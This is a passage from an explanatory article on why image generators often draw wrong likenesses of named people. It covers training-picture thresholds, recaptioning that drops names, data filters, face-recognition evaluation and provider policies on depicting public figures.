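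Other people had plenty of pictures but poor likenesses. The television personality Cacee Cobb was alone in only 6 of her 706 pictures. Sofia Hellqvist, now a Swedish princess, was alone in 67 of 1,296, and Charli D'Amelio, who became famous on TikTok, was alone in 82 of 472. If only the solo pictures counted, all three would fall well below the threshold. Verma and colleagues suggest that a caption attached to several faces makes it hard for the model to learn which face belongs to which name. That is plausible, but group photographs account for only about 20% of the people with many pictures and low scores, and the team found no common cause for the rest.

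### Can one person stand in for another?

The method assumes that two people with the same number of pictures will get about equally good likenesses. Without this assumption, the score of someone with 300 pictures couldn't be used to estimate how well the model would draw someone else if it had 300 pictures of them. To test it, Verma and colleagues took pairs of subjects whose counts differed by fewer than ten and averaged the differences in their scores. The averages for the four sets were close to zero, between −0.0088 and 0.0023.

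Averaging the differences weakens this test, because positive and negative differences cancel. If one pair differs by +0.2 and another by −0.2, the average is zero even though neither pair matches. Many of the pairs must also come from the bottom of the range, where subjects are clustered and almost all score near zero. More than two dozen of the celebrities had no pictures.

Another of the team's experiments tested the assumption more directly, and the results count against it. The team trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 further on exactly 400 pictures of each of five people who had become prominent too recently to be in its original data. The average scores ranged from 0.30 for Akshata Murty, the wife of a former British prime minister, to 0.38 for the Lebanese politician Hashim Safi al-Din. Different selections of 400 pictures usually changed a person's score by only 0.02 or 0.03, so chance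 is unlikely to explain the gap. Some faces, or some people's photographs, are easier for the model to learn than others.

The team also concluded from this experiment that every picture of a person contributes equally, since the selection of pictures made little difference. But each random selection of 400 would contain a similar mixture of useful and useless pictures, so the scores would be similar even if the model learned far more from a close-up than from a crowd scene, as Cacee Cobb's case suggests.

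The method also assumes that no other factor that rises with picture count improves the likeness. But famous people may also have clearer photographs and more consistent captions. The text encoder may already have learned their names from its own training on other image-text pairs, which the count leaves out.

Verma and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 further on 50 to 800 pictures of each of ten newly prominent politicians, mixed with random LAION images to make 10,000 in all. Because they set the number of pictures themselves, fame could not influence it. At 250 pictures, the average score reached 0.26, the level typical of politicians above the threshold. That is close to the 234 they had estimated for this model without extra training.

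The match is encouraging, but it relies on the older estimate. The revised figures for politicians are 284 for version 1.1 and 302 for version 1.5. The conditions also differed, since 250 pictures made up one in 40 of the images in the experiment, compared with about one in 9 million in the original training. The experiment shows that a few hundred pictures can be enough, but the closeness of the two numbers may be partly luck.

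### The logarithmic rise

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, describe a gradual improvement instead of a threshold. They found that a model's performance on a concept rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of training pictures that show it:

score = a + b × log₁₀(number of pictures)

Here b is the gain from each tenfold increase. The study covered 34 models and 4,029 concepts, mostly things such as goldfish and hats. A picture counted toward a concept only if its caption named the concept and an image-tagging network detected it in the picture.

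The clearest evidence comes from ten CLIP models, which match images with texts and whose answers are either right or wrong. The trend held when the team removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, so near-copies of the test images do not explain it.

The other 24 models were text-to-image generators, none newer than 2023. Udandarao and colleagues took prompts from eight existing collections, generated four pictures for each, and scored them automatically for aesthetics and, with CLIPScore, for agreement with the prompt. Both scores rose with the logarithm of frequency. Human ratings from HEIM and from the team's own small evaluation showed similar trends.

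Neither score measures likeness, so these results are only indirect evidence about it. The logarithmic rule is well supported for recognising everyday concepts but much less so for drawing a particular person.

If the rule does hold for named subjects, doubling the whole dataset would not help the long tail, the many subjects that each appear only rarely in the training data, catch up with common ones. Suppose that every tenfold increase in pictures adds 10 points to a likeness score. Johnny Depp, with about 90,000 pictures, would then score about 25 points more than the actress Jillie Mack, with 273. Doubling the pictures of each would add about 3 points to both scores, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3, and the gap would remain about 25 points.

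A developer could instead collect more pictures of Mack alone. Another 2,457 would give her ten times as many and raise her score by 10 points, while the same gain for Depp would take more than 800,000. But doing this for 100,000 people as obscure as Mack would take about 250 million pictures, and enough pictures of some of them may not exist.

Collecting more web data is unlikely to correct the imbalance by itself. Udandarao and colleagues found that a large share of concepts were rare in each dataset they examined. The same concepts tended to be rare across datasets, even though the datasets came from different sources and had been filtered differently.

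### A threshold or a smooth curve?

A threshold suggests that a model suddenly becomes able to draw a person, while a logarithmic rise has no such moment. The experiment with ten newly prominent politicians allows a comparison, because Verma and colleagues recorded the average score at each number of pictures:

| Pictures of each person | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average imitation score | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

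Each doubling of the number of pictures added between 0.05 and 0.09 to the score, which is close to what a logarithmic rule predicts. The score rose rather steeply between 200 and 250 pictures, from 0.21 to 0.26, but it had been climbing well before that. It also fell by 0.02 between 700 and 800 pictures, so small irregularities may be noise.

The threshold of 250 pictures in this experiment depends on counting 0.26 as success. Requiring 0.19 would have lowered it to 150, and requiring 0.31 would have raised it to 500. A smooth curve always produces a threshold once someone sets the required likeness, so the two findings are compatible.

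Change-point detection does not settle the question either, because it can find a step in scores that rise steadily. For example, six subjects ordered by picture count might score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. The total squared error around their overall average is about 0.044. Splitting the sequence in the middle and using a separate average for each half reduces the error to 0.010, which looks like a clear improvement even though the scores never jump.

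The logarithmic rule cannot hold over the whole range. If likeness kept improving at the rate in the table, someone with 90,000 pictures would score about 0.8, but the highest scores among the celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.1 were around 0.5. For someone with three pictures, the rule gives a negative score, while real scores stay near zero. Scores most likely stay flat for the first few dozen pictures, rise through the hundreds and low thousands, and then level off. The imitation threshold is a point on the rising part of this curve.

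Averages may also hide sharper changes for individual people. If each of the ten politicians became recognisable quite suddenly, but at a different number of pictures, their average would still rise smoothly. We would need separate curves for many people to tell whether each becomes recognisable gradually or suddenly.

### Larger datasets and newer models

Kaptur's *Can AI Images Be Traced Back to Their Sources* describes an experiment closer to the ideal one, in which researchers removed every picture of one person or by one artist and looked at how the output changed. With a model trained on 1,336 artworks, they found that a generated picture most closely matched a fifteenth-century painting. When they removed everything by Robert Campin, one of the two painters scholars attribute it to, the output changed substantially. With a model trained on 50,000 artworks, removing everything by Thomas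 Jones left the generated picture essentially unchanged.

This is compatible with the idea that a model needs a certain number of an artist's pictures to reproduce that artist's style. These examples begin with whatever the model happened to draw, and it can learn most of what it needs to draw a landscape from other artists' landscapes. A user who asks for Thomas Jones by name wants something the model can learn only from his pictures. The experiment suggests that a large model can make a convincing painting without having learned much from any one painter, which would also explain how it can produce an attractive picture that misses the named style.

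Verma and colleagues do not claim that their thresholds apply to larger models or other datasets, where the thresholds could be lower or higher. A better text encoder might learn a name from fewer pictures. More pictures might be needed if the dataset was recaptioned, because replacing a picture's original text with a machine-written description can remove the name. For a newer model, the useful count is therefore the number of pictures whose captions still included the name during training.

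## What do captions, filtering and compression remove?

A subject can be common on the web but rare in the training data. Developers rewrite most captions, discard pictures that fail their quality tests and shrink the rest, and each step can weaken the link between a name and an appearance. Researchers have measured how one widely used filter affects paintings and illustrations. Losing names when captions are rewritten could plausibly explain many wrong faces, but no published experiment seems to have measured this effect in an image generator.

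### How a caption loses a name

Many web pages attach a short text, known as alt text, to each picture. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, describes this text as noisy and more about a picture's context than its visual content. This makes alt text less useful for teaching a model what "to the left of" means, but it can help with named subjects because the context often includes the name. For example, the alt text "Frida Kahlo, self-portrait" identifies the woman but describes almost nothing in the picture. A captioning model that sees only the pixels may write "a painting of a woman with flowers in her hair", which describes the picture better but omits her name.

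Replacing the original text in this way is called recaptioning. In an early experiment, *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023), a team asked people to describe what they saw in each picture in one or two sentences, trained a captioning model on the answers, used it to relabel their training images and trained an image generator on the result. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 popularised the practice that year, and *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3 among the many later models that adopted it. Recaptioning is useful because detailed captions make models much better at following complicated prompts.

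Some recent projects use none of the text that originally came with their images. Zeng and colleagues captioned 168 million images from public datasets using the instruction "Describe the image in detail using one paragraph", and trained their model only on such captions. *GPIC* (2026), a collection of images with permissive licences, also replaces alt text and other source information with machine-written captions. Of these, 45% are short, 45% medium, 9% long and 1% lists of keywords.

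In *LLaDA-Image*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 220 million samples, more than 90% of which have no text. For these, the model learns from features of the picture itself. Two captioning models described the rest from the image alone, so a name can enter the training text only if the captioning model recognises the subject or the name is written in the picture.

Current captioning models recognise some famous people, so recaptioning probably keeps the best-known names and loses many others. If an actor has 4,000 named photographs on the web and the captioning model names him in 5% of them, only 200 named pictures remain. That is near the bottom of the range at which older Stable Diffusion models began to reproduce a person.

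Recaptioning can also attach the wrong name. *Public Domain 12M* (2024), which describes a set of about 12 million public-domain images, raises the concern that its captioning model might credit old paintings to living artists with similar styles. A generator trained on those captions could then produce a consistent but false version of an artist's style. To reduce this risk, the names of artists who were still living after 1954 were removed from the captions, using a list of artists. Some users suspect that names were also deliberately removed from Flux's training text, but this documented case concerns only artists and has no known connection with Flux.

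### Has anyone measured the loss?

The closest experiment tested models that describe images rather than generate them. In *CapsFusion*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained such models on the same images with either the original web captions or machine-written ones. In the paper's examples, the model trained on web captions could name celebrities and famous artworks, while the one trained on machine-written captions gave only generic descriptions.

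Yu and colleagues traced the problem to the captioning model's training data. One of its datasets had replaced names with general terms, turning a caption about Justin Timberlake at a named festival into "pop artist performs at the festival in a city". The loss of names did not show up on COCO, a standard test that compares a model's captions with human-written ones, because those captions rarely need names. The model trained on 100 million machine-written captions scored 96.9 on COCO, while the one trained on web captions scored 85.5.

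This is good evidence that recaptioning can remove knowledge of named subjects, but it doesn't show how much current generators have lost. The team gave examples instead of counting how many names each model knew, and captioning models have improved since 2023. The result fits the generic faces Flux drew for Casey Wilson, but Black Forest Labs has not disclosed Flux's training data, so nobody outside the company can check whether her name was in the captions.

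Common quality checks would miss the loss of names. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) count the checkable claims a caption makes about its picture. They recognise eight kinds: objects, attributes, relations, counts, style, camera, lighting and visible text. None of these covers who a person is. On one dataset, the first 64 words of their own captions made about 15 claims on average. "Frida Kahlo, self-portrait" would make very few, so replacing it with a long description that doesn't name her would look like an improvement.

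Tests of the finished generator can be just as insensitive. When Zeng and colleagues cut the number of different training images from about 88 million to 4.4 million, the score on DPG-Bench, a test of prompt following, fell only from 85.56 to 84.67. A developer who relied on this test would see little harm in discarding 95% of the images, even if that removed most of the long tail. PRISM-Bench, another of their tests, includes a prompt that names the fashion model Lindsey Wixson, but it measures prompt following and aesthetics, not likeness.

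Their work suggests another reason a name might fail. A model trained only on long captions scored 0.17 on the short prompts of GenEval, a test with simple objects, while one trained only on short captions scored 0.47. The long-caption model scored 0.73 after a language model expanded the prompts. A bare prompt such as "a picture of the person" followed by a name may therefore fail partly because it is short. A tester can check this by also putting the name in a longer prompt.

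Some developers now put names back into captions. Yu and colleagues used a language model to merge each web caption with its machine-written counterpart, and a model trained on the merged captions could again name people and artworks. For its open-weight model *Z-Image* (2025), Alibaba used information that came with a picture to name public figures in the captions. On FactIP, Z-Image scored about the same as Qwen-Image, FLUX.2-dev and HunyuanImage 3.0, which are three to thirteen times as large. Better captions may have made up for its smaller size, but the models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show this.

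### What aesthetic filters do to art

Developers often score each picture with an aesthetic predictor and discard those below a cut-off. A widely used one is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small network that turns a picture's CLIP embedding into a score from 1 to 10. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, found that about 60% of the predictor's training images were photographs from a competition website, 34% were AI-generated pictures, and 6% came from LAION-Logos, a set rated by 18 volunteers.

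They ran the predictor on 81,444 artworks from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of art. The shares that reach two common cut-offs, calculated from their counts, differ greatly:

| Subject or artist | Pictures | Score of 6 or more | Score of 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 46.7% | 11.7% |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 39.8% | 4.9% |
| Illustrations | 1,902 | 7.4% | 0.6% |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 0% | 0% |
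| Édouard Cortès | 214 | 100% | 97.2% |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 4.2% | 0% |
| Andy Warhol | 107 | 5.6% | 0% |

Illustrations make up 2.3% of the collection but only about 0.5% of the pictures that score at least 6.5. Filtering at this score can also remove nearly all the work of a painter who is common on the web. It would keep only one of Picasso's 762 pictures, but 208 of the 214 by Cortès, a much less famous painter of Paris streets.

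How much an aesthetic filter removes depends on its cut-off. The median score for every row in the table is above 4.5, so a filter set at 4.5 would keep more than half of each group. LAION used that cut-off for its largest aesthetic dataset, which has about 1.2 billion images. The version with scores of at least 6.5 has only about 625,000 images, and researchers mostly use it to fine-tune models that have already learned from broader data. The audit did not test how much a model forgets about Picasso during such fine-tuning.

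*ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) found that the predictor gave disproportionately high scores to anime and casual snapshots, though this was based on a small set of examples. Taylor and colleagues also found that DeviantArt and Redbubble, where many independent artists share or sell their work, were among the most common sources of pictures scoring at least 6.5. The filter may therefore favour polished digital art while removing older prints and book illustrations. The WikiArt figures do not show that aesthetic filtering always reduces the share of cartoons.

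### Filters that affect logos, names and licensed work

Filters can also remove images for being too plain. The Z-Image team discards images with large areas of uniform colour around the edges, and images that compress into very small files, because they contain little visual information. Chen, Chen and colleagues require more than 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and at least 0.15 bytes per pixel, so the smallest acceptable file is about 157 kilobytes. A flat two-colour logo on a white background can easily be smaller than that.

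Neither team reports how many logos its tests removed. Logos also appear on shopfronts, shirts and packaging, and photographs of these usually pass such tests. The model therefore probably sees fewer clean, frontal copies and learns the logo mainly from pictures in which it is small, tilted or partly hidden.

Filtering can also remove pictures with a lot of text. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes filtering a set of 39 million web images. Of the tests applied after an initial check for size and shape, the aesthetic score removed the most pictures. Colourless images with a lot of text tended to score low, while professional-looking photographs and paintings tended to score high. Such a filter would be more likely to remove posters and packaging than oil paintings.

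Filters that check captions can also remove names. The Z-Image team uses a version of CLIP to discard pictures that match their alt text poorly. If that model never learned an obscure actress's name, it may give correct alt text a low score. The LLaDA-Image team discards captions that contain private information or in which the captioning model refused to answer. These rules could remove pictures of identifiable people, but the team doesn't report how often that happened.

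Licence rules exclude some subjects predictably. A public-domain collection has plenty of nineteenth-century landscapes but few authorised pictures of modern characters or recent paintings, however popular they are. *Public Domain 12M* also includes only images from the upper half of its aesthetic scores.

An opt-out, a request from an artist that a developer not use their work, can remove almost all of that artist's work from a dataset while barely changing its size. If an illustrator withdraws 500 pictures from a set of 440 million, the set loses about one picture in 880,000, but the model may have nothing left to learn the illustrator's style from.

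### Text encoders and rare names

Even a correct caption helps only if the text encoder preserves the name. The encoder must represent "Casey Wilson" differently enough from other names for the denoising network to learn to connect the name with her face, but it doesn't need any information about her appearance. This is harder for rare names that resemble common ones. The similarity between "Thandie Newton" and "Thandiwe Newton" helped because both names belong to one actress, but the same similarity between two different people's names could cause the model to confuse them.

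Caption length is a more definite limit, because standard CLIP encoders process at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and discard the rest. Oh and colleagues found that more than 99.8% of their captions were longer than that. A name near the end of such a caption would never reach the image generator. Newer models often use language models that accept much longer text, so this problem mainly affects older systems and those that still rely on CLIP.

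It is unclear whether newer encoders handle rare names better. CLIP learned from pictures paired with text, so its embedding of a name may already contain information about the person's appearance. A language model trained on text alone could have learned this information only from written descriptions.

Zeng and colleagues compared several kinds of encoder and found that T5Gemma, a family of language models, performed best overall. Adding a CLIP-style encoder to it raised the PRISM-Bench score from 56.4 to 57.7. They measured prompt following, image quality and lettering but did not test rare names separately, so the suspicion that encoders represent names poorly is reasonable but still needs a direct test.

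### What the autoencoder blurs

The autoencoder can lose detail even when the caption and text encoder work perfectly. To measure this, researchers compress a real picture, expand it again and compare the result with the original. A common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / e)

Here e is the root-mean-square error of the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. A higher PSNR means a closer copy. *WeLM-Image* (2026), a report from Tencent's WeChat team, gives scores for six autoencoders:

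| Autoencoder | Everyday photographs, 512 pixels | Posters with text, 1,024 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| WeLM-Image | 34.89 | 38.49 |
| FLUX.2 | 34.61 | 37.13 |
| FLUX | 34.20 | 37.99 |
| Qwen-Image | 33.60 | 37.98 |
| NextStep | 33.12 | 36.47 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 32.32 | 36.54 |

The errors on photographs are small, ranging from about 4.6 out of 255 for the best score to about 6.2 for the worst. The posters score higher despite their lettering, probably because they have twice the resolution and large plain areas that are easy to copy. WeLM-Image leads on posters, perhaps partly because its decoder had extra training on pictures with text.

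These averages can hide serious damage to a small face. A face of 40 by 40 pixels covers 0.6% of a 512 by 512 photograph. If the error is 4 everywhere, the PSNR is 36.1. If the error rises to 20 in the face alone, enough to ruin its finer features, the PSNR falls only to 35.5. The report has no separate score for faces, so its results don't reveal how often this happens.

The autoencoder also keeps less information about a smaller face. Five of the six autoencoders reduce each block of 8 by 8 pixels to one cell, so the 40-pixel face becomes a grid of 5 by 5 cells. HunyuanImage's autoencoder uses blocks of 16 by 16, which leaves fewer than three cells in each direction. A face that fills a portrait has thousands of cells and should lose little detail. FLUX's autoencoder copies photographs accurately, so compression probably doesn't explain the generic close-ups of Casey Wilson.

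Low-resolution training probably does more harm. Many developers begin training on images of 256 by 256 pixels to save computation. Shrinking a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to that size reduces a face 100 pixels wide to 25 pixels, and the autoencoder then compresses it further. The caption may still name a person whose distinguishing features are no longer visible.

Later training at higher resolution can repair some of this loss. When Zeng and colleagues moved from 256 to 512 pixels, their model's score for rendering long texts rose from 0.75 to 0.92. The score improved by a similar amount when they left out the datasets made for lettering, so the higher resolution itself seems to have helped. They did not run a similar test on faces or logos.

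### Alibaba's attempt to repair the data

*From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a data pipeline, built by a team at Alibaba, that tries to correct several of these losses together. The team started with more than 100 million entries from Wikidata, a public database of people, places, works and other things. They ranked the entries with PageRank, which scores an entry highly if other prominent entries link to it, and removed those with negligible scores. They then used a vision-language model to check whether each remaining entry was a meaningful concept and to estimate how widely the public would recognise it. These steps left about 3 million names.

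For each name, the team retrieved pictures from the web and used a vision-language model to check that they showed the right subject. It also collected pictures in five categories: celebrities, landmarks, plants, animals, and popular characters and franchises. Filtering left more than 27 million pairs of images and named entities. Because each search begins with a name, this method restores the link between picture and name that ordinary recaptioning may remove.

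Spread evenly over 3 million names, 27 million pairs would give each name only nine pictures. They could instead give 90,000 subjects 300 pictures each, roughly what older Stable Diffusion models needed. Wang and colleagues don't report how the pairs are distributed. Their main collection of 440 million images may contain many more pictures of the same subjects, but the ranking discards the least prominent people from the start.

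The team also avoids strict aesthetic filtering in early training, so that old photographs and other imperfect but informative pictures remain, and it describes some of their defects in the captions. It removes only some of the pictures with white backgrounds, which should preserve more logos and product shots. Later, it removes low-quality web sources and finishes with a small, carefully selected set, balanced across categories to limit the forgetting of rare subjects.

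The team's captioning model describes details less specifically when its confidence is low. This prevents false identifications, but it could also replace "Frida Kahlo" with "a woman". The team also writes separate entity descriptions, which may keep the name, but it does not report how often they do.

Wang and colleagues trained two models on this data, with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters. The models averaged 3.93 and 3.94 out of 5 on a benchmark for editing existing pictures. The paper includes only example images for generation from text. It has no test of named subjects and no comparison with a model trained without the 27 million pairs, so it doesn't show how much the pairs help. Measuring that would require training an otherwise identical model without them and comparing the likenesses both models produce for the same names.

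## Why does a picture of a named person often show someone else?

A generated portrait can have the right age, hair and clothes and still look like a stranger, because identity depends on small differences in the shape and spacing of facial features. People notice these differences in faces they know well but often miss them in unfamiliar ones. A fan may reject a portrait that a crowdworker accepts, so evaluators need a comparison that doesn't depend on the viewer.

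General image embeddings such as CLIP's are a poor choice for telling people apart. Two bearded men in dark suits tend to get similar captions, so training on captions did little to teach CLIP to distinguish them.

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024), an earlier version of their study of imitation thresholds, Verma, Rassin and colleagues used a face-recognition network instead. Developers train such a network on many photographs of each person, so that it places pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people far apart.

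### How evaluators measure a likeness

Alper and colleagues first used a program that detects a face, locates points such as the eyes and mouth, and rotates and scales the picture to put those points in standard positions. Without this alignment, a tilted head could lower the score. The face network then turns the aligned picture into an embedding.

The face-detection program found no face in about 6% of the SDXL models' pictures for invented names, and returned a black image for each. Four black images are identical, so they would have looked like a perfectly consistent face. Alper and colleagues therefore dropped any name for which detection failed on even one picture.

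The next step is to collect reference photographs, preferably several, since a single one may show the person at an unusual age or angle. Verma and colleagues took the first hundred Google Images results for each name, used a face network to select a group of similar faces, and checked the group by hand. The manual check revealed that the software had selected pictures of Jeff Bezos for Miguel Bezos.

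Evaluators also need a cut-off to get a yes-or-no answer. Verma and colleagues compared each celebrity's reference photographs with each other, and then with photographs of other celebrities. The lowest average similarity for one person's photographs was 0.56, and the highest for different people was 0.36. They set the cut-off at the midpoint, 0.46.

Two tests with the same network and the same cut-off can give different results for the same portrait. Suppose a generated portrait of an actor has similarities of 0.52, 0.50, 0.47, 0.44 and 0.31 to five reference photographs, the last of which shows him thirty years younger. The average is about 0.45, so the portrait narrowly fails a test that averages the scores. It easily passes a test that requires only one match, because its highest score is 0.52. Verma and colleagues used the one-match rule to decide whether a training picture showed a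 celebrity.

The 0.46 cut-off made no errors on the reference photographs, but this result is probably optimistic. The software had chosen those photographs partly because they looked alike, which raises the same-person scores. The pairs of different people may also have been too easy to tell apart. A generator that doesn't know an actress will usually draw a woman of about the right age and ethnicity, who is harder to distinguish from the actress than a random celebrity is. A stricter test would set the cut-off using pairs of different people matched by age, sex and ethnicity.

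### Why the best scores stopped near 0.5

In the imitation study, even the celebrities with the most training pictures scored only about 0.5. That is above the cut-off and not far below what a real photograph might get, since some of the celebrities' own photographs averaged 0.56 when compared with each other.

The remaining difference may have several causes. Each score is an average over many pictures, so occasional failures pull it down. The generator may also make small, consistent errors in a face that viewers still recognise. The published averages don't show how much each cause contributes.

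Scores from different networks are not comparable, so the 0.76 that the best-known artists reached on Verma and colleagues' style network doesn't mean that Stable Diffusion copied painters better than faces. The style network gives higher scores to everything. Even artists whom the model had barely seen score about 0.2 on it, while unknown faces score close to zero on the face network.

### How a face network can distort comparisons between groups

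Verma and colleagues first measured imitation with a network called FaceNet and found large differences in scores between demographic groups. These differences came partly from the measurement, because FaceNet was poor at distinguishing people within some of the groups.

Suppose a face network gives two unrelated people from one group a similarity of 0.05 and two unrelated people from another group 0.35. An image generator that has learned no individual faces, and draws a generic face of the right group each time, will score about 0.05 for the first group and 0.35 for the second. The second score is higher because the network is worse at telling people in that group apart, but it will make the generator seem to have partly learned their faces.

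To choose a better network, the team compared eight on photographs of 60 celebrities, ten in each of six groups defined by skin tone and sex. They looked for high similarity between photographs of the same person, low similarity between different people, and little variation between groups. InsightFace and Amazon's Rekognition did best, and the team chose InsightFace because it is open source. With so few people in each group, the comparison could reveal only large distortions.

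One of the networks that varied a lot between groups was called ArcFace. Alper and colleagues also used ArcFace, but in a version that InsightFace supplies. Many networks share the ArcFace training method, so evaluators need to name the exact version they used. Even a good version does not remove the problem. Alper and colleagues collected human ratings, and the automatic score correlated with them less strongly for women (0.47) than for men (0.65).

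### ImplicitBench: celebrity results from 2024

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, introduced ImplicitBench, which includes about 300 celebrities from ten professions. The researchers generated four pictures for each prompt with six models, compared the faces with five real photographs of the person using ArcFace, and applied a cut-off. The success rates for five of the professions were:

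| Model | Politicians | Actors | Athletes | Singers | Poets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 61% | 71% | 60% | 50% | 33% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 76% | 57% | 60% | 36% | 50% |
| SDXL | 78% | 64% | 63% | 72% | 50% |
| Midjourney | 72% | 80% | 44% | 54% | 20% |
| DALL-E 2 | 45% | 33% | 68% | 18% | 13% |
| DALL-E 3 | 51% | 42% | 40% | 18% | 16% |

The prompts describe the celebrities without naming them, so a model that can generate a celebrity's face could still fail because it doesn't identify who is meant. Yang and colleagues also found that success rose with fame, which they estimated from the number of search results for each person. We would expect this from the imitation thresholds, but famous people may also be easier to identify from a description.

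They attribute the lower DALL-E scores largely to OpenAI's privacy rules. Those rules probably explain much of the difference for actors and singers, but DALL-E 2 had the highest score for athletes. With about 30 people in each profession, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, so many of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The low scores for poets may also have a simpler cause. The list includes Li Bai, who lived in eighth-century China, long before photography. Any reference pictures of him must be later artists' inventions, so a face network cannot determine whether a new portrait looks like him. The same problem applies to Mozart and Shakespeare, for whom only paintings or engravings exist. All six models are now several generations old, so the table shows how models performed in early 2024.

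### NAMESAKES: tests from 2026

NAMESAKES, the dataset from Alper and colleagues, is a cleaner test because its prompts use names. It covers 1,269 people with English Wikipedia pages, from world-famous stars to people few readers look up. The researchers used page views to measure fame and chose people fairly evenly across the range.

More famous people got better likenesses in all four models, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53, so fame accounts for 13% to 28% of the variation in likeness. The models still gave many well-known people a stranger's face. Wikipedia readership is an imperfect guide to how often someone appears in training pictures.

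Alper and colleagues wanted a test that works without reference photographs, so they measured how much the four portraits of each name differ from one another. If each embedding has length 1, the spread is:

spread = 1 − (length of the average embedding)²

Four identical portraits have an average of length 1 and a spread of 0, while four portraits with no similarity have an average of length 0.5 and a spread of 0.75. For invented names, SDXL's spread was 0.58, which corresponds to an average similarity of about 0.23 between portraits. This remaining similarity is probably because a name suggests the same sex and ethnicity each time.

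A small spread is a sign that the model has learned a face. A second measure is whether the average face for a name closely resembles the average for some other name, which suggests a generic face. Together, the two measures accounted for 58% of the variation in likeness for SDXL but only 35% for FLUX.1-dev, where the figure was 44% for men and 15% for women. The method is therefore useful for screening many names, but it provides only weak evidence about any one of them.

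The results also suggest that Black Forest Labs, which is suspected of removing people's names from Flux's training data, probably did not remove all of them. If it had, famous names should have produced no better likenesses than obscure ones, but likeness rose with fame in both Flux models. Among the more famous half of the names, the method could also tell real names from invented ones 83% of the time for FLUX.1-dev, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of that success could come from the invented spellings suggesting a different nationality. The results are compatible with a partial loss of names through recaptioning.

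NAMESAKES includes none of the leading commercial products of 2026. Those have celebrity scores on FactIP, which relies on a judge model. *Mandela-Bench* (2026) edited well-known images, in some cases replacing a celebrity's face with a synthetic one, and found that vision-language models tend to recall the familiar image instead of noticing the change. A judge with this weakness might accept a portrait with the right costume and pose but the wrong face, so the FactIP scores are worth checking with a face network.

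### What OpenAI allows

A provider can also stop its model from showing a face it has learned. OpenAI's rules on this changed a lot in three years. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a product that refused or altered requests for public figures, refused the styles of living artists, and replaced branded objects with generic ones.

In 2025, OpenAI relaxed the rule on public figures for GPT-4o. Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour there, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company didn't want to judge who was important enough to protect, so it created an opt-out list. eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* pointed out that OpenAI kept its refusal for living artists, in the same words as in 2023. The rules were stricter for editing a picture of a real person than for drawing one from a name. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos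 in line with our policies* (2025) required the person's explicit consent before a user edited the picture.

OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. They prohibit using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", but do not ban pictures of public figures as such. They also prohibit impersonation, intimate images without consent, political campaigning, election interference and attempts to infringe intellectual property. The last of these could cover protected characters, but the policies have no specific rule on characters or artists' styles. A product may still refuse requests for public figures, characters or artists' styles under more detailed internal rules.

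OpenAI was stricter with video. According to *Creating with Sora safely*, its Sora app tried to block depictions of public figures unless they had consented through a feature called characters.

The Decoder reported in 2025 that xAI, the maker of Grok, placed fewer restrictions on image generation than OpenAI did. Google and Midjourney set their own rules, so they may refuse different requests than OpenAI does. Black Forest Labs can attach licence terms to the weights it releases, but it cannot check each request that users run on their own computers.

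### Arguments for restriction and access

The main argument for restricting pictures of named people is that an accurate likeness makes deception easier. A fake picture of a candidate can spread widely just before a vote, and a fake picture of an executive can support a fraud. OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that the greater realism of ChatGPT Images 2.5 could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes, including political and sexual ones. Closing a coverage gap for faces therefore increases the risk. Sexual images can also harm the person shown even when every viewer knows they are fake, so labeling them as fake does not prevent that harm.

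The argument for allowing pictures of named people is that satire, news and education often need to show a particular person. In 2023, one of OpenAI's test prompts asked for Kim Jong-un playing a ukulele on a Hawaiian beach in a floral shirt. ChatGPT changed his name to "a political leader", which removed the point of the joke. A teacher who wants an illustration of Nelson Mandela has the same problem if the product draws an unnamed elderly politician. Jang adds that people can easily imagine the harm from a permissive rule, but may overlook the good uses that a strict rule prevents because they never see them.

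An opt-out list lets people choose whether they are depicted, but they have to know it exists, and the dead cannot use it. In October 2025, OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora after his estate complained about disrespectful videos, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025). The company recognised "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but said that public figures and their families should ultimately have control. Relatives with that control, however, could also prevent criticism or accurate teaching.

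Much of the disagreement is about whether to restrict the likeness or its use. Banning likenesses is easier to enforce but also blocks harmless pictures. If providers ban only deceptive use, they can allow an obvious caricature, but they have to guess what the user will do with the picture. The choice is easier for sexual images, because satire and education rarely need them. It is harder during elections, when voters have good reason to mock candidates but a convincing fake could do the most damage.

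### Four ways to withhold a subject

Providers can withhold a person, style, logo or character at several stages, and each leaves different evidence:

| What the provider does | What a tester sees | What would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
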